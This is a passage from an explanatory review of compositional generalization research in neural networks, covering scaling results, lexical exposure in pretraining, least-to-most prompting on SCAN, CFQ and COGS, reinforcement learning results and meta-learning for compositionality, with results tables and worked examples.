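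The wrong answers help explain the flat curves. Larger fine-tuned models were better at the form of the output, such as matching brackets, but they tended to stick too closely to patterns in the training data. When a user asked for a "Tuesday morning meeting with my team", T5-Small correctly looked up the team and invited its members. T5-11B instead titled the event "Team Meeting", treating the words as part of an ordinary calendar request. On one GeoQuery split, it translated "what river flows through" a place as a query for rivers located there. The sequence it wrote appeared 51 times in training, while the correct one appeared only 4 times. In 72% of its errors on that split, it chose a three-symbol sequence that was more common in training than the correct one.

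Qiu and colleagues did not see the same trend with prompt tuning or in-context learning, where most or all of the connections stay fixed. This suggests that fine-tuning gave the larger models more opportunity to learn accidental patterns in a small training set, which cancelled out the benefit of their size. That is probably not the whole explanation, since larger models have done better than smaller ones after fine-tuning on other tasks. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) studied a shortcut in which a model assumes that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. A model that relies on it would infer "the lawyer thanked the judge" from "the judge thanked the lawyer". Larger fine-tuned models relied on this shortcut much less, and models also relied on it less after longer training.

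The curves for in-context learning depended on the choice of exemplars as well as on the model. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", a program that looks for similar wording may pick "Schedule a meeting with Alex". "Who is my manager" would be more useful, because it shows how to look up a manager. When Qiu and colleagues let the program use the correct answer to choose exemplars, the largest PaLM's score on the calendar test rose from 12% to 46%. On COGS, many errors came from details of the notation, such as the different forms for "a boy", "the boy" and "James". Qiu and colleagues also used only one simple prompt format, and prompts that split a command into parts soon gave very different results on SCAN.

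The prompt-tuning scores for the calendar test show how little a curve can reveal in advance. The first four models scored zero, and nothing in those scores pointed to 24% for the fifth. Exact-match accuracy can hide earlier progress, because one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose an answer has 20 symbols and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance of a perfect answer is p²⁰:

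| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady improvement on single symbols would then look like a long failure followed by sudden success. Real errors are not independent, and Qiu and colleagues did not report per-symbol accuracy, so this may not be what happened with T5.

Their comparison has other weaknesses. They ran each experiment once and chose the training settings using smaller models, which may have put the largest ones at a disadvantage. They also used T5 for prompt tuning and PaLM for in-context learning, so those two curves differ in the model as well as the method. The contrast between fine-tuning and prompt tuning is cleaner because both used the same five T5 models. Depending on which of those two methods a forecaster looked at in 2022, the effect of scale could have appeared flat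 or steep.

### Words the models had already met

Pretrained models may also score well because they saw the tested combinations during pretraining. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but a model pretrained on web text has almost certainly seen the word in that position. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compared this to an experiment in which children hear the made-up word "wug" and must give its plural. If the experimenter had used "slug", a child could have answered "slugs" from memory.

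They replaced the 21 controlled words in COGS in two ways. First, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. The model processes such a string as a series of fragments already in its vocabulary. Second, they added a new symbol to the vocabulary for each word, with a new vector that was not used in pretraining. They then fine-tuned T5-Base until it had perfectly learned every training example that contained the new words.

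They also wrote a control test, made of new sentences that use the replaced words only in the roles they had in training. If a model fails there, the words themselves are causing trouble, whether or not it can recombine them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are the ones to compare:

| Form of the controlled words | All withheld combinations | Lexical gaps only | Control test |
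|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| Invented strings | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New vectors, set at random | 32 | 37 | 79 |
| New vectors, set to the average of the old ones | 6 | 7 | 38 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 percentage points when tested with invented strings. But the models did about as well with these strings on withheld combinations as on the control test, so most of the loss seems to come from handling odd words rather than recombining them. When the new words were random new vectors instead, the model handled them fairly well in familiar roles (79%) but mostly failed in new ones (37%), which is a failure of generalisation.

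People in experiments learn new words as strings of familiar sounds or letters, so the invented strings are the fairer comparison with humans. However, if a system applied rules to symbols, its performance would not depend on how a word was stored once it had learned the word, and T5's performance depended heavily on this. Lake and Baroni forecast that models trained on larger data sets would struggle to take in a new word. The T5 results support that forecast when the word is introduced as a new vector, and much less when it is introduced as a string.

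In a further experiment with new vectors, Kim and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. A T5-Small with no pretraining scored 75%, and the fully pretrained one scored 28%. They called this inverse scaling, in which more data makes a model worse. But the scores did not decline steadily. They fell to 52% at 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then rose to 79% at 100 million. The fully pretrained model had also learned from a different collection of text.

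*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) later confirmed the main result, reporting that replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining. A similar problem affects models that match pictures with captions. In a controlled test described in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the tested combinations had appeared in training.

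Exposure to the test words is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of pretraining. Orhan found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also did much better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Such text contains some English, but far fewer occurrences of test words such as "hedgehog". Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse, so the benefit seems to depend on material that resembles language in some way. Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining works partly as a kind of meta-learning, in which a model trained on many different patterns learns how to pick up new ones.

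Researchers can invent a new word, but it is difficult to find a sentence structure that was certainly absent from a large model's training text. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) makes this point about its own results, in which the pretrained model Llama 2 beat a transformer trained from scratch but still did worse on new structures than on familiar ones. For many large models, nobody outside the developer knows what the training text contained, and it may have included SCAN itself.

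Pretraining helped much less with the structural gaps in COGS than with the lexical ones. With real words, T5-Base scored 96% on the 18 lexical gaps and 83% overall, which implies only about 5% on the three structural gaps. Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned models reached about 90% overall, more than a model could score by solving the lexical gaps alone, but they used a simpler notation without numbered variables. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts describe one COGS task on which no current model had made any progress. Kim and Linzen's forecast that COGS would require a stronger structural bias was therefore more accurate for structures than for words.

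### What scale can do when the training data is right

The effect of size is hard to isolate when a model's training text is unknown. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, avoided this problem by generating all their data and training every network from scratch. Their tasks are mathematical functions rather than language tasks. Each function is built from a small set of modules, and the network must compute functions that combine the modules in new ways.

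A module is a grid of numbers, Θₖ, and a task combines up to K of the M available modules. The weight zₖ, between 0.5 and 1, sets the strength of each chosen module. For an input x, the correct output is

f(x) = Ω × ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and Ω is a final grid that all tasks share. Redhardt and colleagues call this family of tasks a hyperteacher. The network that has to learn it is a multilayer perceptron, one of the plainest designs, with no attention and nothing built in for handling parts. It receives x and a description of the task.

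The network's predictions on withheld tasks improved as the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased, and in many cases became almost perfect. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. In one set of experiments, each task combined up to three of 16 modules, and the network received one of six kinds of task description, including a list of weights, an instruction in words and a handful of worked examples. With every kind of description, the predictions of large enough networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs for withheld tasks.

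A larger network could simply have memorised more tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a more economical solution exists. Memorising requires room for every combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three out of 32. A network that represents each module once and adds up the chosen ones needs far less room. Their proof constructs such a network and shows that, to keep the error below ε, the number of neurons only has to grow in proportion to

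1/√ε + M

Doubling the number of modules therefore at most doubles the number of neurons, while the number of combinations of three rises almost ninefold. The more modules there are, the greater the advantage of the general solution over memorising. The theorem does not show that training will find this solution. Redhardt and colleagues cite other evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions, but they leave the question open.

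The networks that succeeded had also formed internal representations of the modules that made up each task. A simple linear formula could recover which modules a task contained, and how strongly, from a network's internal activity, and it was more accurate for networks that generalised better. Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked this kind of structure, but these networks developed it in training.

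Success also depended on which combinations were in the training data. Every module had to appear, and the combinations had to link all the modules, directly or through other modules. If modules A and B occur only with each other, and C and D only with each other, different hyperteachers can produce identical training data but give different outputs for A combined with C. No network of any size could then determine from the data which output is correct. Accuracy also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

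The add-jump split has a similar gap, because "jump" never occurs with any other word in training. If the analogy holds, a larger network would not help, but pretraining might, because ordinary English connects "jump" with "twice" and "around". The analogy is imperfect, since SCAN networks trained from scratch did extend the rules to an isolated verb once Patel and colleagues gave them enough other verbs to learn from.

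Other recent work also suggests that variety matters. In vision models, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that the diversity of the data mattered, not its sheer quantity. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) tested robots on commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The success rate on new combinations was 85.1% with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but 29% with 4, 4 and 3. The smaller language also had fewer training commands (about 16 instead of 60), so the experiment does not separate variety from quantity. Either way, a very small language, such as SCAN with its 13 words, can make a learner look less capable than it is.

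Redhardt and colleagues showed that scaling can produce compositional generalization on artificial tasks whose coverage they could control exactly. They acknowledge that nobody knows which real training sets would meet the same conditions. They first circulated the paper in July 2025 as *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. By October they had changed the title to say that scaling "can" lead to it, which is closer to what they showed.

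### Lucky runs and late gains

Curves of average accuracy can also mislead, because networks that differ only in their random starting points sometimes learn very different things. When Furrer and colleagues trained the Evolved Transformer on the "around right" split, its accuracy averaged 30.2%, with a standard deviation of 28.4 points. Pretraining can reduce this variation. It cut T5-Small's standard deviation on the "turn left" split from 15.4 points to 5.8.

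Suppose that one run in ten finds the general solution and scores 100%, while the other nine score zero. A researcher who trains the network five times will see no success at all with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

and will report an average of 0%. There is a further 33% chance of exactly one success, which gives an average of 20% and also looks like failure. The researcher will therefore report 20% or less about 92% of the time, even though the network is able to learn the rule. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If a change in size or training then raised the share of successful runs to nine in ten, the average would climb to 90%, although no single run had ever scored anything between zero and 100%.

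Bad luck of this kind does not explain the original failure on add-jump. Lake and Baroni's best version averaged only 1.2% over five runs, so no run can have scored more than 6%, and none had found the rule.

A network may also find a general solution long after it seems to have finished learning, an effect called grokking. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that reuses the same layers. They trained it on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that join two of them, the way "Where was Barack's wife born?" joins a fact about Barack with one about Michelle. They left 2,000 of the facts out of the training questions. The network mastered the training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to work out the middle link ("Michelle" in the example) for questions about those 2,000 facts. It did not answer those questions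 reliably until after a million steps, so a researcher who stopped when training accuracy levelled off would have recorded a failure.

More varied training data helped the network learn faster. When He and colleagues added questions that used the withheld facts in both positions, though in different pairs from those in the test, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. Even the network trained for a million steps had not learned a fully general rule. After they taught it new facts, it could often use one as the first link in a question but failed when the new fact came second.

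## Least-to-most prompting on SCAN, 2022

Qiu and colleagues' PaLM models did poorly on most tests of new combinations when prompted with exemplars that paired a question with its answer and showed no steps in between. In the same year, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google found that a different kind of prompt let a model solve almost all of SCAN, including the length split, on which the largest T5 had scored 2.0%. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they had the model split each command into simpler ones and then translate these in order, starting with the simplest. They took the method's name from educational psychology, where it means a graded series of prompts that helps a student learn a new skill.

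### Splitting a command and building it up again

The method uses two prompts and involves no training. On SCAN it works as follows:

1. **Decomposition.** The first prompt contains eight exemplars of commands split into parts. For instance, "run left twice and run right" becomes "run left", "run left twice" and "run right". A new command follows, and the model lists its parts in the same way.
2. **Translation.** The second prompt contains 14 exemplars of commands with their actions, most of them with an explanation. The explanation for "jump right thrice" starts from the answer to "jump right", which is RTURN JUMP, and repeats it three times. The simplest part of the new command follows, and the model translates it.
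3. **Reuse.** A program adds the model's answer to the end of the second prompt, followed by the next part. The model can then draw on its earlier answers. The last item is the whole command.

The models could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so Zhou and colleagues shortened the answers with notation from the programming language Python, such as LOOK × 2 for LOOK LOOK. A separate script then wrote out the actions in full. The table works through "look around right thrice and walk twice":

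| Command given to the model | Answer in shorthand | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| look right | RTURN + LOOK | 2 |
| look around right | (RTURN + LOOK) × 4 | 8 |
| look around right thrice | (RTURN + LOOK) × 4 × 3 | 24 |
| walk twice | WALK × 2 | 2 |
| the whole command | (RTURN + LOOK) × 4 × 3 + WALK × 2 | 26 |

The full answer has 26 actions, more than the maximum of 22 in the length split's training set. But the model doesn't have to work out "around right thrice" all at once. By the third line it has already translated "look around right", so it only has to repeat the result. SCAN has no recursion, so even its longest commands, which produce 48 actions, take at most seven such steps.

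### Results on SCAN

Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most prompting with two simpler methods. Standard prompting used the 14 translation exemplars without their explanations. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which exemplars include the reasoning that leads to the answer, used the same 14 with their explanations but no decomposition. They tried all three methods on three OpenAI models, two of them specialised in computer code. The table gives accuracy on the length split in per cent:

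| Prompting method | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Least-to-most | 99.7 | 76.0 | 60.7 |

The best model did equally well on every other split and on the full set of commands. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from 100 commands, so its 76.0% could be off by about eight points either way. The chain-of-thought prompt already contained everything in the translation prompt, so the gain of more than 83 points for code-davinci-002 must come from splitting the command and reusing the answers, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

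The best model failed on 13 of the 3,920 test commands, never because it split the command wrongly. In six, it miscounted when "twice" or "thrice" followed "around". For "run around right thrice", it repeated RTURN RUN nine times instead of 12. None of the 14 translation exemplars combines "around" with "twice" or "thrice", so the model had to work out this combination itself. In the other seven, out of 1,956 test commands with "after", it translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order, as if "after" meant "and". These errors look much more like the occasional slips of a learner who knows the rules than the "turn left" network's errors did, although they all involve just two constructions.

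In 7 of 20 failures that the team examined, the older code model went wrong at the first stage by splitting the command badly. For example, it went straight from "run left" to "run around left twice". Most of text-davinci-002's failures involved "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and it once made up an action, LOOK_LEFT. Accuracy with the same prompts ranged from 61% to 99.7%, depending on the model.

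A second test shows how the method copes with much longer inputs. The model reads a list of words and joins their last letters, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The exemplars had two and three words, and the test lists had up to 12. With least-to-most prompting, the model solved the first two words, then the first three, and so on, adding one letter each time. With standard prompting, code-davinci-002 got every list wrong. The table gives its accuracy with the other two methods, in per cent:

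| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | Expected if each step succeeds 97.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 | 93 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 | 88 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 | 84 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 | 80 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 | 76 |

The last column is a simple calculation. A list of n words takes n − 1 steps, and if each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is

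pⁿ⁻¹

With p at 0.975, this comes close to the least-to-most scores at every length. Accuracy apparently fell because small errors accumulated, with errors hardly more likely late in a long list than in a short one. Most of the errors fit this explanation, since the model usually dropped or doubled a letter while joining. Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Lengthening the chain-of-thought prompt to eight exemplars did not close the gap with least-to-most prompting, as accuracy reached only 38.4% on lists of 12 words.

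### From commands to questions

SCAN's commands are easy to split because a few words, such as "and" and "twice", always mark where to split them. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended least-to-most prompting to CFQ and COGS, whose English sentences are harder to split. CFQ also uses more than 50 Freebase types and relations, too many to explain in a single prompt, and its phrases do not have fixed translations. In one question, "a art director" (sic) translates as a type of person, and in another as a statement that someone was the art director of a particular film.

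Their version, dynamic least-to-most prompting, deals with these problems in order:

1. A series of prompts has the model mark the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases of the question, which gives a tree of its parts.
2. A program compares this tree with the trees of stored training examples. It picks between 4 and 35 exemplars that together cover as many of the parts as possible.
3. The program turns the tree into a list of simpler but complete questions, such as "What was directed by M3". The model translates them in order, and each answer goes into the next prompt.

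For each of CFQ's three MCD splits, Drozdov and colleagues stored 1,000 randomly chosen examples, about 1% of the training set. Using code-davinci-002, they averaged 95.0% on the three tests, and no split fell below 94%. The other rows of the table are earlier results that they cite for models trained on the whole training set:

| Method | Training examples used | CFQ, MCD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 95,743 | 49.5 |
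| T5-3B, fine-tuned with a simplified form of the queries | 95,743 | 83.9 |
| LeAR, a specialised architecture | 95,743 | 90.9 |
| Dynamic least-to-most prompting | 1,000 | 95.0 |

On COGS, Drozdov and colleagues chose 89 training examples by hand, added 28 fixed ones and scored 99.2%. Given that overall score, at least 83% of the answers must have been correct for each of the 21 kinds of withheld combination, including the three structural ones on which Kim and Linzen's networks had scored between 0% and 2%. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because Drozdov and colleagues used the simpler notation without numbered variables and added any missing closing brackets before marking.

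Decomposition mattered less on CFQ than on SCAN. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, standard prompting scored 80.8%, chain-of-thought 87.2% and least-to-most 94.4%. The two simpler methods each took a vote among 16 answers, which gave them some advantage. Even so, 80.8% is surprisingly high for standard prompting, since Qiu and colleagues' largest PaLM had averaged only 8% on CFQ with in-context learning.

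Several differences could account for this. Drozdov and colleagues used a model specialised in code, chose their exemplars differently and replaced Freebase's codes with readable names such as "art_directed". They tested the changed queries on a fine-tuned T5-Base, and its scores stayed within one or two points of published results. But a model that sees only 15 exemplars has more to gain from readable names than one trained on 95,743 examples.

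### What the prompts supplied

Before these results, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that an ordinary transformer would not reliably carry out SCAN commands much longer than its examples, and that prediction failed. How many other sceptical predictions also failed depends on which parts of the solution came from the model and which parts people supplied.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the 14 translation exemplars to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. The exemplars include "jump left" and "jump right thrice", the kind of combination that the add-jump split keeps out of training. Zhou's team used the same prompts for every split, so their add-jump result is not a solution to Lake and Baroni's original problem. Bastings's team had already shown that a single composed "jump" command in training greatly helps even a small GRU.

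However, the add-jump split was no longer the main obstacle for pretrained models. Most sizes of T5 had nearly solved it after fine-tuning on data that withheld the combinations, although T5's pretraining had included "jump" in ordinary English. T5 had failed on the length split, where the objection has less force. The longest answer among the translation exemplars has 8 actions, compared with 22 in the split's training set, so the model had to extend its answers much further beyond its examples than the earlier networks did.

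The SCAN prompts included some test material. One of the eight decomposition exemplars is "look around right thrice and walk", which takes 25 actions and therefore belongs in the length split's test set. It also contains a template, "around" followed by "thrice", that is missing from the split's training set. The exemplar breaks the command into parts without giving its actions, but it still shows how to approach the hardest phrase. CFQ provides a cleaner test because Drozdov and colleagues took their stored examples from each split's training set, which lacks the combinations that the split withholds.

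A more serious objection is that people worked out how to break the problem down. Lake and Baroni had blamed the SCAN failures on an inability to extract systematic rules from training data. In least-to-most prompting, the researchers extract the rules and write them into the exemplars, so high scores mainly show that the model can apply rules. In the method's defence, people who learn a procedure usually get an explanation too, and the model still had to generalise from 22 exemplars to 20,910 commands. None of the decomposition exemplars contains "around" with "twice", for example, yet none of the model's 13 failures came from breaking a command down incorrectly.

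Zhou and colleagues also tried least-to-most prompting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using one exemplar with two steps. Accuracy rose only from 61% with chain-of-thought prompting to 62%, and from 39% to 45% on problems that need at least five steps. When they wrote the decomposition by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. They concluded that the main difficulty is finding the right subproblems, and that the method did so well on SCAN because its commands are easy to break down. They also found that exemplars for one subject do not transfer well to another, so exemplars for arithmetic do not teach a model to break down a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

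For COGS, Drozdov and colleagues also supplied some of the repetition themselves. Some sentences contain up to 12 nested clauses, so they applied one prompt, which removes the outermost clause, repeatedly until none was left. Kim and Linzen had suggested that COGS would require a stronger structural bias than transformers have. Their forecast largely holds despite the method's score of 99.2%, because the prompts and the program around the model were designed to follow the structure of the sentence.

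A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could go further and say that a symbol system does the crucial work, with a network as one of its components. This seems too strong for SCAN, where the program only copies text from one prompt to the next and the model does the splitting, translating and combining. For some tasks a single prompt can cover both stages, as it did for GSM8K, and the model then writes the whole solution without a program in between.

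The Python shorthand also made the task easier. It shrinks an answer with 48 actions to four action names and a few numbers, so the model does not have to keep count through a long string or predict where to stop. Newman's team had found that predicting where to stop caused much of the trouble on the length split. The shorthand cannot explain the success by itself, because the other two methods also used it and scored below 17%. Zhou and colleagues also gave the model a few examples of how to expand the shorthand, and it did so correctly 99.7% of the time. If the errors at the two stages are independent, the model could do the whole task without the script about 99.4% of the time.

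A last concern is that the model may have already seen the test. SCAN had been public on GitHub since 2017, and code-davinci-002 had extra training on computer code. But if it had memorised the commands and their answers, standard prompting should have worked too, and it scored only 16.7%. The shorthand answers also do not appear in SCAN's files. These two facts rule out simple recall of the answers, but the model may still have known SCAN's rules from published descriptions. The large gap between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 could reflect that knowledge or greater skill with Python notation.

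Drozdov and colleagues made the same argument from standard prompting about CFQ, but it is weaker there because standard prompting reached 80.8%. Their better argument was that the method creates intermediate questions as it runs, which they considered certain to be new to the model.

Leakage from pretraining is subtler and harder to rule out. The model's pretraining data may have included the withheld combinations, as with T5 and the words in COGS, and keeping them out of the exemplars does not prevent this. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage and warn that larger training texts make it worse.

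### Later models without a supplied decomposition

By 2026, ordinary fine-tuned models did well on CFQ without anyone splitting the questions for them, but the length split still defeated them. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. They first fine-tuned each model on the correct answers and then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. For each training item the model wrote eight answers. Each answer's weight in the update depended on how it compared with the others:

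advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

In one version, only a completely correct answer earned a reward. The other gave partial credit for using the right actions or the right pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where the two versions differ:

| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
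| Llama, fine-tuning only | 12 | 69 | 81 | 81 |
| Llama, with reinforcement learning | 18–23 | 71–72 | 83–84 | 83–84 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 18 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | 22–23 | 79 | 83 | 81 |

The CFQ scores are about twice what the largest T5 reached in 2020. On the length split, the scores remain close to the 19.8% that a network can get without producing the missing template. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. When Fu and Liu gave each version of one model ten tries per command, every version, with or without reinforcement learning, produced at least one correct answer for about 24% of commands. Many wrong answers were nearly right. In the best Llama run, answers matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions on average, but only 23% were correct throughout.

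Fu and Liu's method rewards the final answer and does not require intermediate steps, so it does not show what a model could do by reasoning in writing first. Their models are also small by the standards of 2026. Still, the length-split result shows that several billion parameters, pretraining and reinforcement learning are not enough on their own.

Networks trained from scratch also needed help. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) automatically extracted templates with open slots from SCAN's training data and gave them to a small transformer, which then scored 47.8% on add-jump and 20.4% on "around right". *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on the full SCAN task for a system trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN. When its researchers placed the system's library of rules in front of each command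 for an ordinary transformer trained on SCAN, the transformer made little use of it. Written rules evidently help only a model that has learned to follow them, as code-davinci-002 had during pretraining.

Showing a model how to split commands does not guarantee success, even with a later model. In *Route-and-Reason*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o hand-written examples of how to split SCAN commands into parts, then had it split new commands and solve the parts in order. It got 68% of 200 commands right, far below the 99.7% of 2022. The two experiments used different models, commands and prompts, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 17% when it did both the splitting and the solving. On a separate set of 100 commands, it solved 38% when a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did the splitting, and 46% after the researchers fine-tuned Qwen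 to split commands. The samples are small, but the results suggest that poor splitting was much of the problem.

Even giving a model the solved parts may not be enough. For *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) built a benchmark closely resembling CFQ from DBpedia, a public database derived from Wikipedia. To answer one question, a model must identify the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent of Malia Obama. It has every part it needs if it can answer "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing results. As the test questions became less similar to the examples, the best score fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09. Even when the input included all the necessary parts with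 their translations, the best score did not exceed 0.57 on the easiest dataset. The best results came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so larger ones may well do better.

Reasoning models could make least-to-most prompting unnecessary. Their developers train them to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so they can break a problem down without an exemplar. *COGITAO* (2025) tested two of them, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on puzzles that require applying transformations, such as moving or rotating objects, on a grid. Both did reasonably well on familiar sequences of transformations and much worse on new ones. Models did better when the prompt named each transformation ("rotate90") than when it used a code ("t1") whose meaning they had to infer. Some of the difficulty therefore came from having to identify the component operations, which the 2022 exemplars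 had spelled out.

Xu and colleagues tested this discovery directly. Each input is a string of four letters, and each output is a grid of 16 cells. Each position in the string holds one of two possible letters, which controls four of the cells. The model sees all 16 possible strings with their grids and must write a program that produces the grids. No combinations are held out for testing, so leaked combinations cannot inflate the score.

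The score depends on how economical the program is. A program that simply lists every example has to store 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 values. One that has found the rule for each letter needs only 2 × (4 + 16) = 40. If L is the number of values in the model's program, with 20 added for each grid it gets wrong, the score is

100 × (320 − L) / 280

and cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. These are the averages for six reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and for five models without such training:

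| Cells that each letter controls | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| One row | 84 | 21 |
| A two-by-two block | 30 | 0.2 |
| One column | 17 | 0.1 |
| Four cells at random | 2 | 1 |

Models trained to reason did much better than the others when each letter controlled a row, probably because a row is an unbroken stretch of text. The other models were mostly older or smaller, so the training may not explain the whole difference. When each letter controlled scattered cells, almost no model found the rules. o3-mini's programs for the scattered cells reproduced nearly all the grids correctly, but they contained an average of 318 values, almost as many as a complete list of the examples. They amount to the lookup table that Goodale and Mascarenhas describe, which behaves faultlessly but has no rule for any of the parts.

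## Meta-learning for compositionality and its critics

Least-to-most prompting succeeds partly because people work out the rules and write them into the exemplars. Researchers have also tried to train networks to find the rules themselves by having them practise on many small languages. Lake and Baroni suggested in 2018 that meta-learning, or learning to learn, might have this effect, and Lake tested the idea on SCAN the next year.

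### Verbs that keep changing their meaning

In ordinary training on SCAN, "walk" always means WALK, and a network can store that fact in its connections. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, made this impossible by changing the meanings of the verbs throughout training. He used 10,000 episodes, each of which is a small language of its own. For every episode he assigned the actions JUMP, RUN, WALK and LOOK to the four verbs at random, so "jump" could mean LOOK in one episode and RUN in the next. Words such as "twice" kept their meaning. The network combined LSTMs with a separate memory and worked through an episode as follows:

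1. It stored 20 commands in the memory together with their answers.
2. It read a new command and compared it, word by word, with the stored ones.
3. It retrieved a weighted mixture of the answers to the most similar commands and used this to write its own answer.

After training, Lake kept the connections fixed and put only the four verbs in the memory, each with its usual action. The network then scored 99.95% on the add-jump test. The same network without the memory, trained in the usual way, scored 0.03%. To get the network to use its memory, Lake also had to train it to reproduce the stored answers. Without that training, it typically still learned fixed words such as "twice" but not the changing verbs, and its score fell to 5.43%.

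The training gave the network more help than the original test did. There are 24 ways to assign four actions to four verbs, and Lake withheld only the one in which all four are correct. In five of the other 23, "jump" still means JUMP, so the network could train on "jump twice" with its real answer. Lake therefore ran a stricter version, in which he added 20 invented verbs and 20 invented actions and never paired "jump" with JUMP. The network still scored 98.71%, while an ordinary network that trained on the enlarged language scored 12.26%. Even in the stricter version, though, the network trained on commands such as "jump twice" in which "jump" had other meanings, whereas the 2018 networks had trained on "jump" only by itself.

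A similar procedure with two extra directions scored 99.96% on "around right". For the length split, Lake trained the network to answer longer commands from shorter examples, but it scored only 16.64%, compared with 7.71% for an ordinary network. He also pointed out that every possible word and action had to appear in training, so the network did not meet Marcus's challenge of generalising outside the training space. He planned to add symbolic machinery to handle new symbols and longer answers. Four years later, he and Baroni instead published a network with less special machinery.

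### One episode of MLC, worked by hand

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) dropped the separate memory and used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. They called their training method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The network reads the query and all the study examples as a single string, then writes its answer.

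They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with a randomly generated grammar. Each grammar has four words that each stand for a coloured circle and three function words that repeat or rearrange the colours. The network receives 14 study examples, but never the grammar itself, and must answer 10 queries. During training, its errors on the queries change its connections. At test the connections are frozen, so anything it infers about a new language exists only in its activity while it processes the input.

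Lake and Baroni kept one grammar out of training and used it to test both the network and people. They varied the words and colours, but in one version "dax" means YELLOW, "fep" RED, "blicket" PINK and "gazzer" GREEN. These four one-word examples and the following ten make up the study set:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| blicket wif | PINK PINK PINK |
| dax wif | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| blicket zup fep | PINK RED PINK |
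| fep zup dax | RED YELLOW RED |
| blicket kiki fep | RED PINK |
| dax kiki blicket | PINK YELLOW |
| blicket kiki fep wif | RED RED RED PINK |
| fep kiki dax zup blicket | YELLOW PINK YELLOW RED |
| blicket wif kiki fep | RED PINK PINK PINK |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | PINK RED YELLOW RED |

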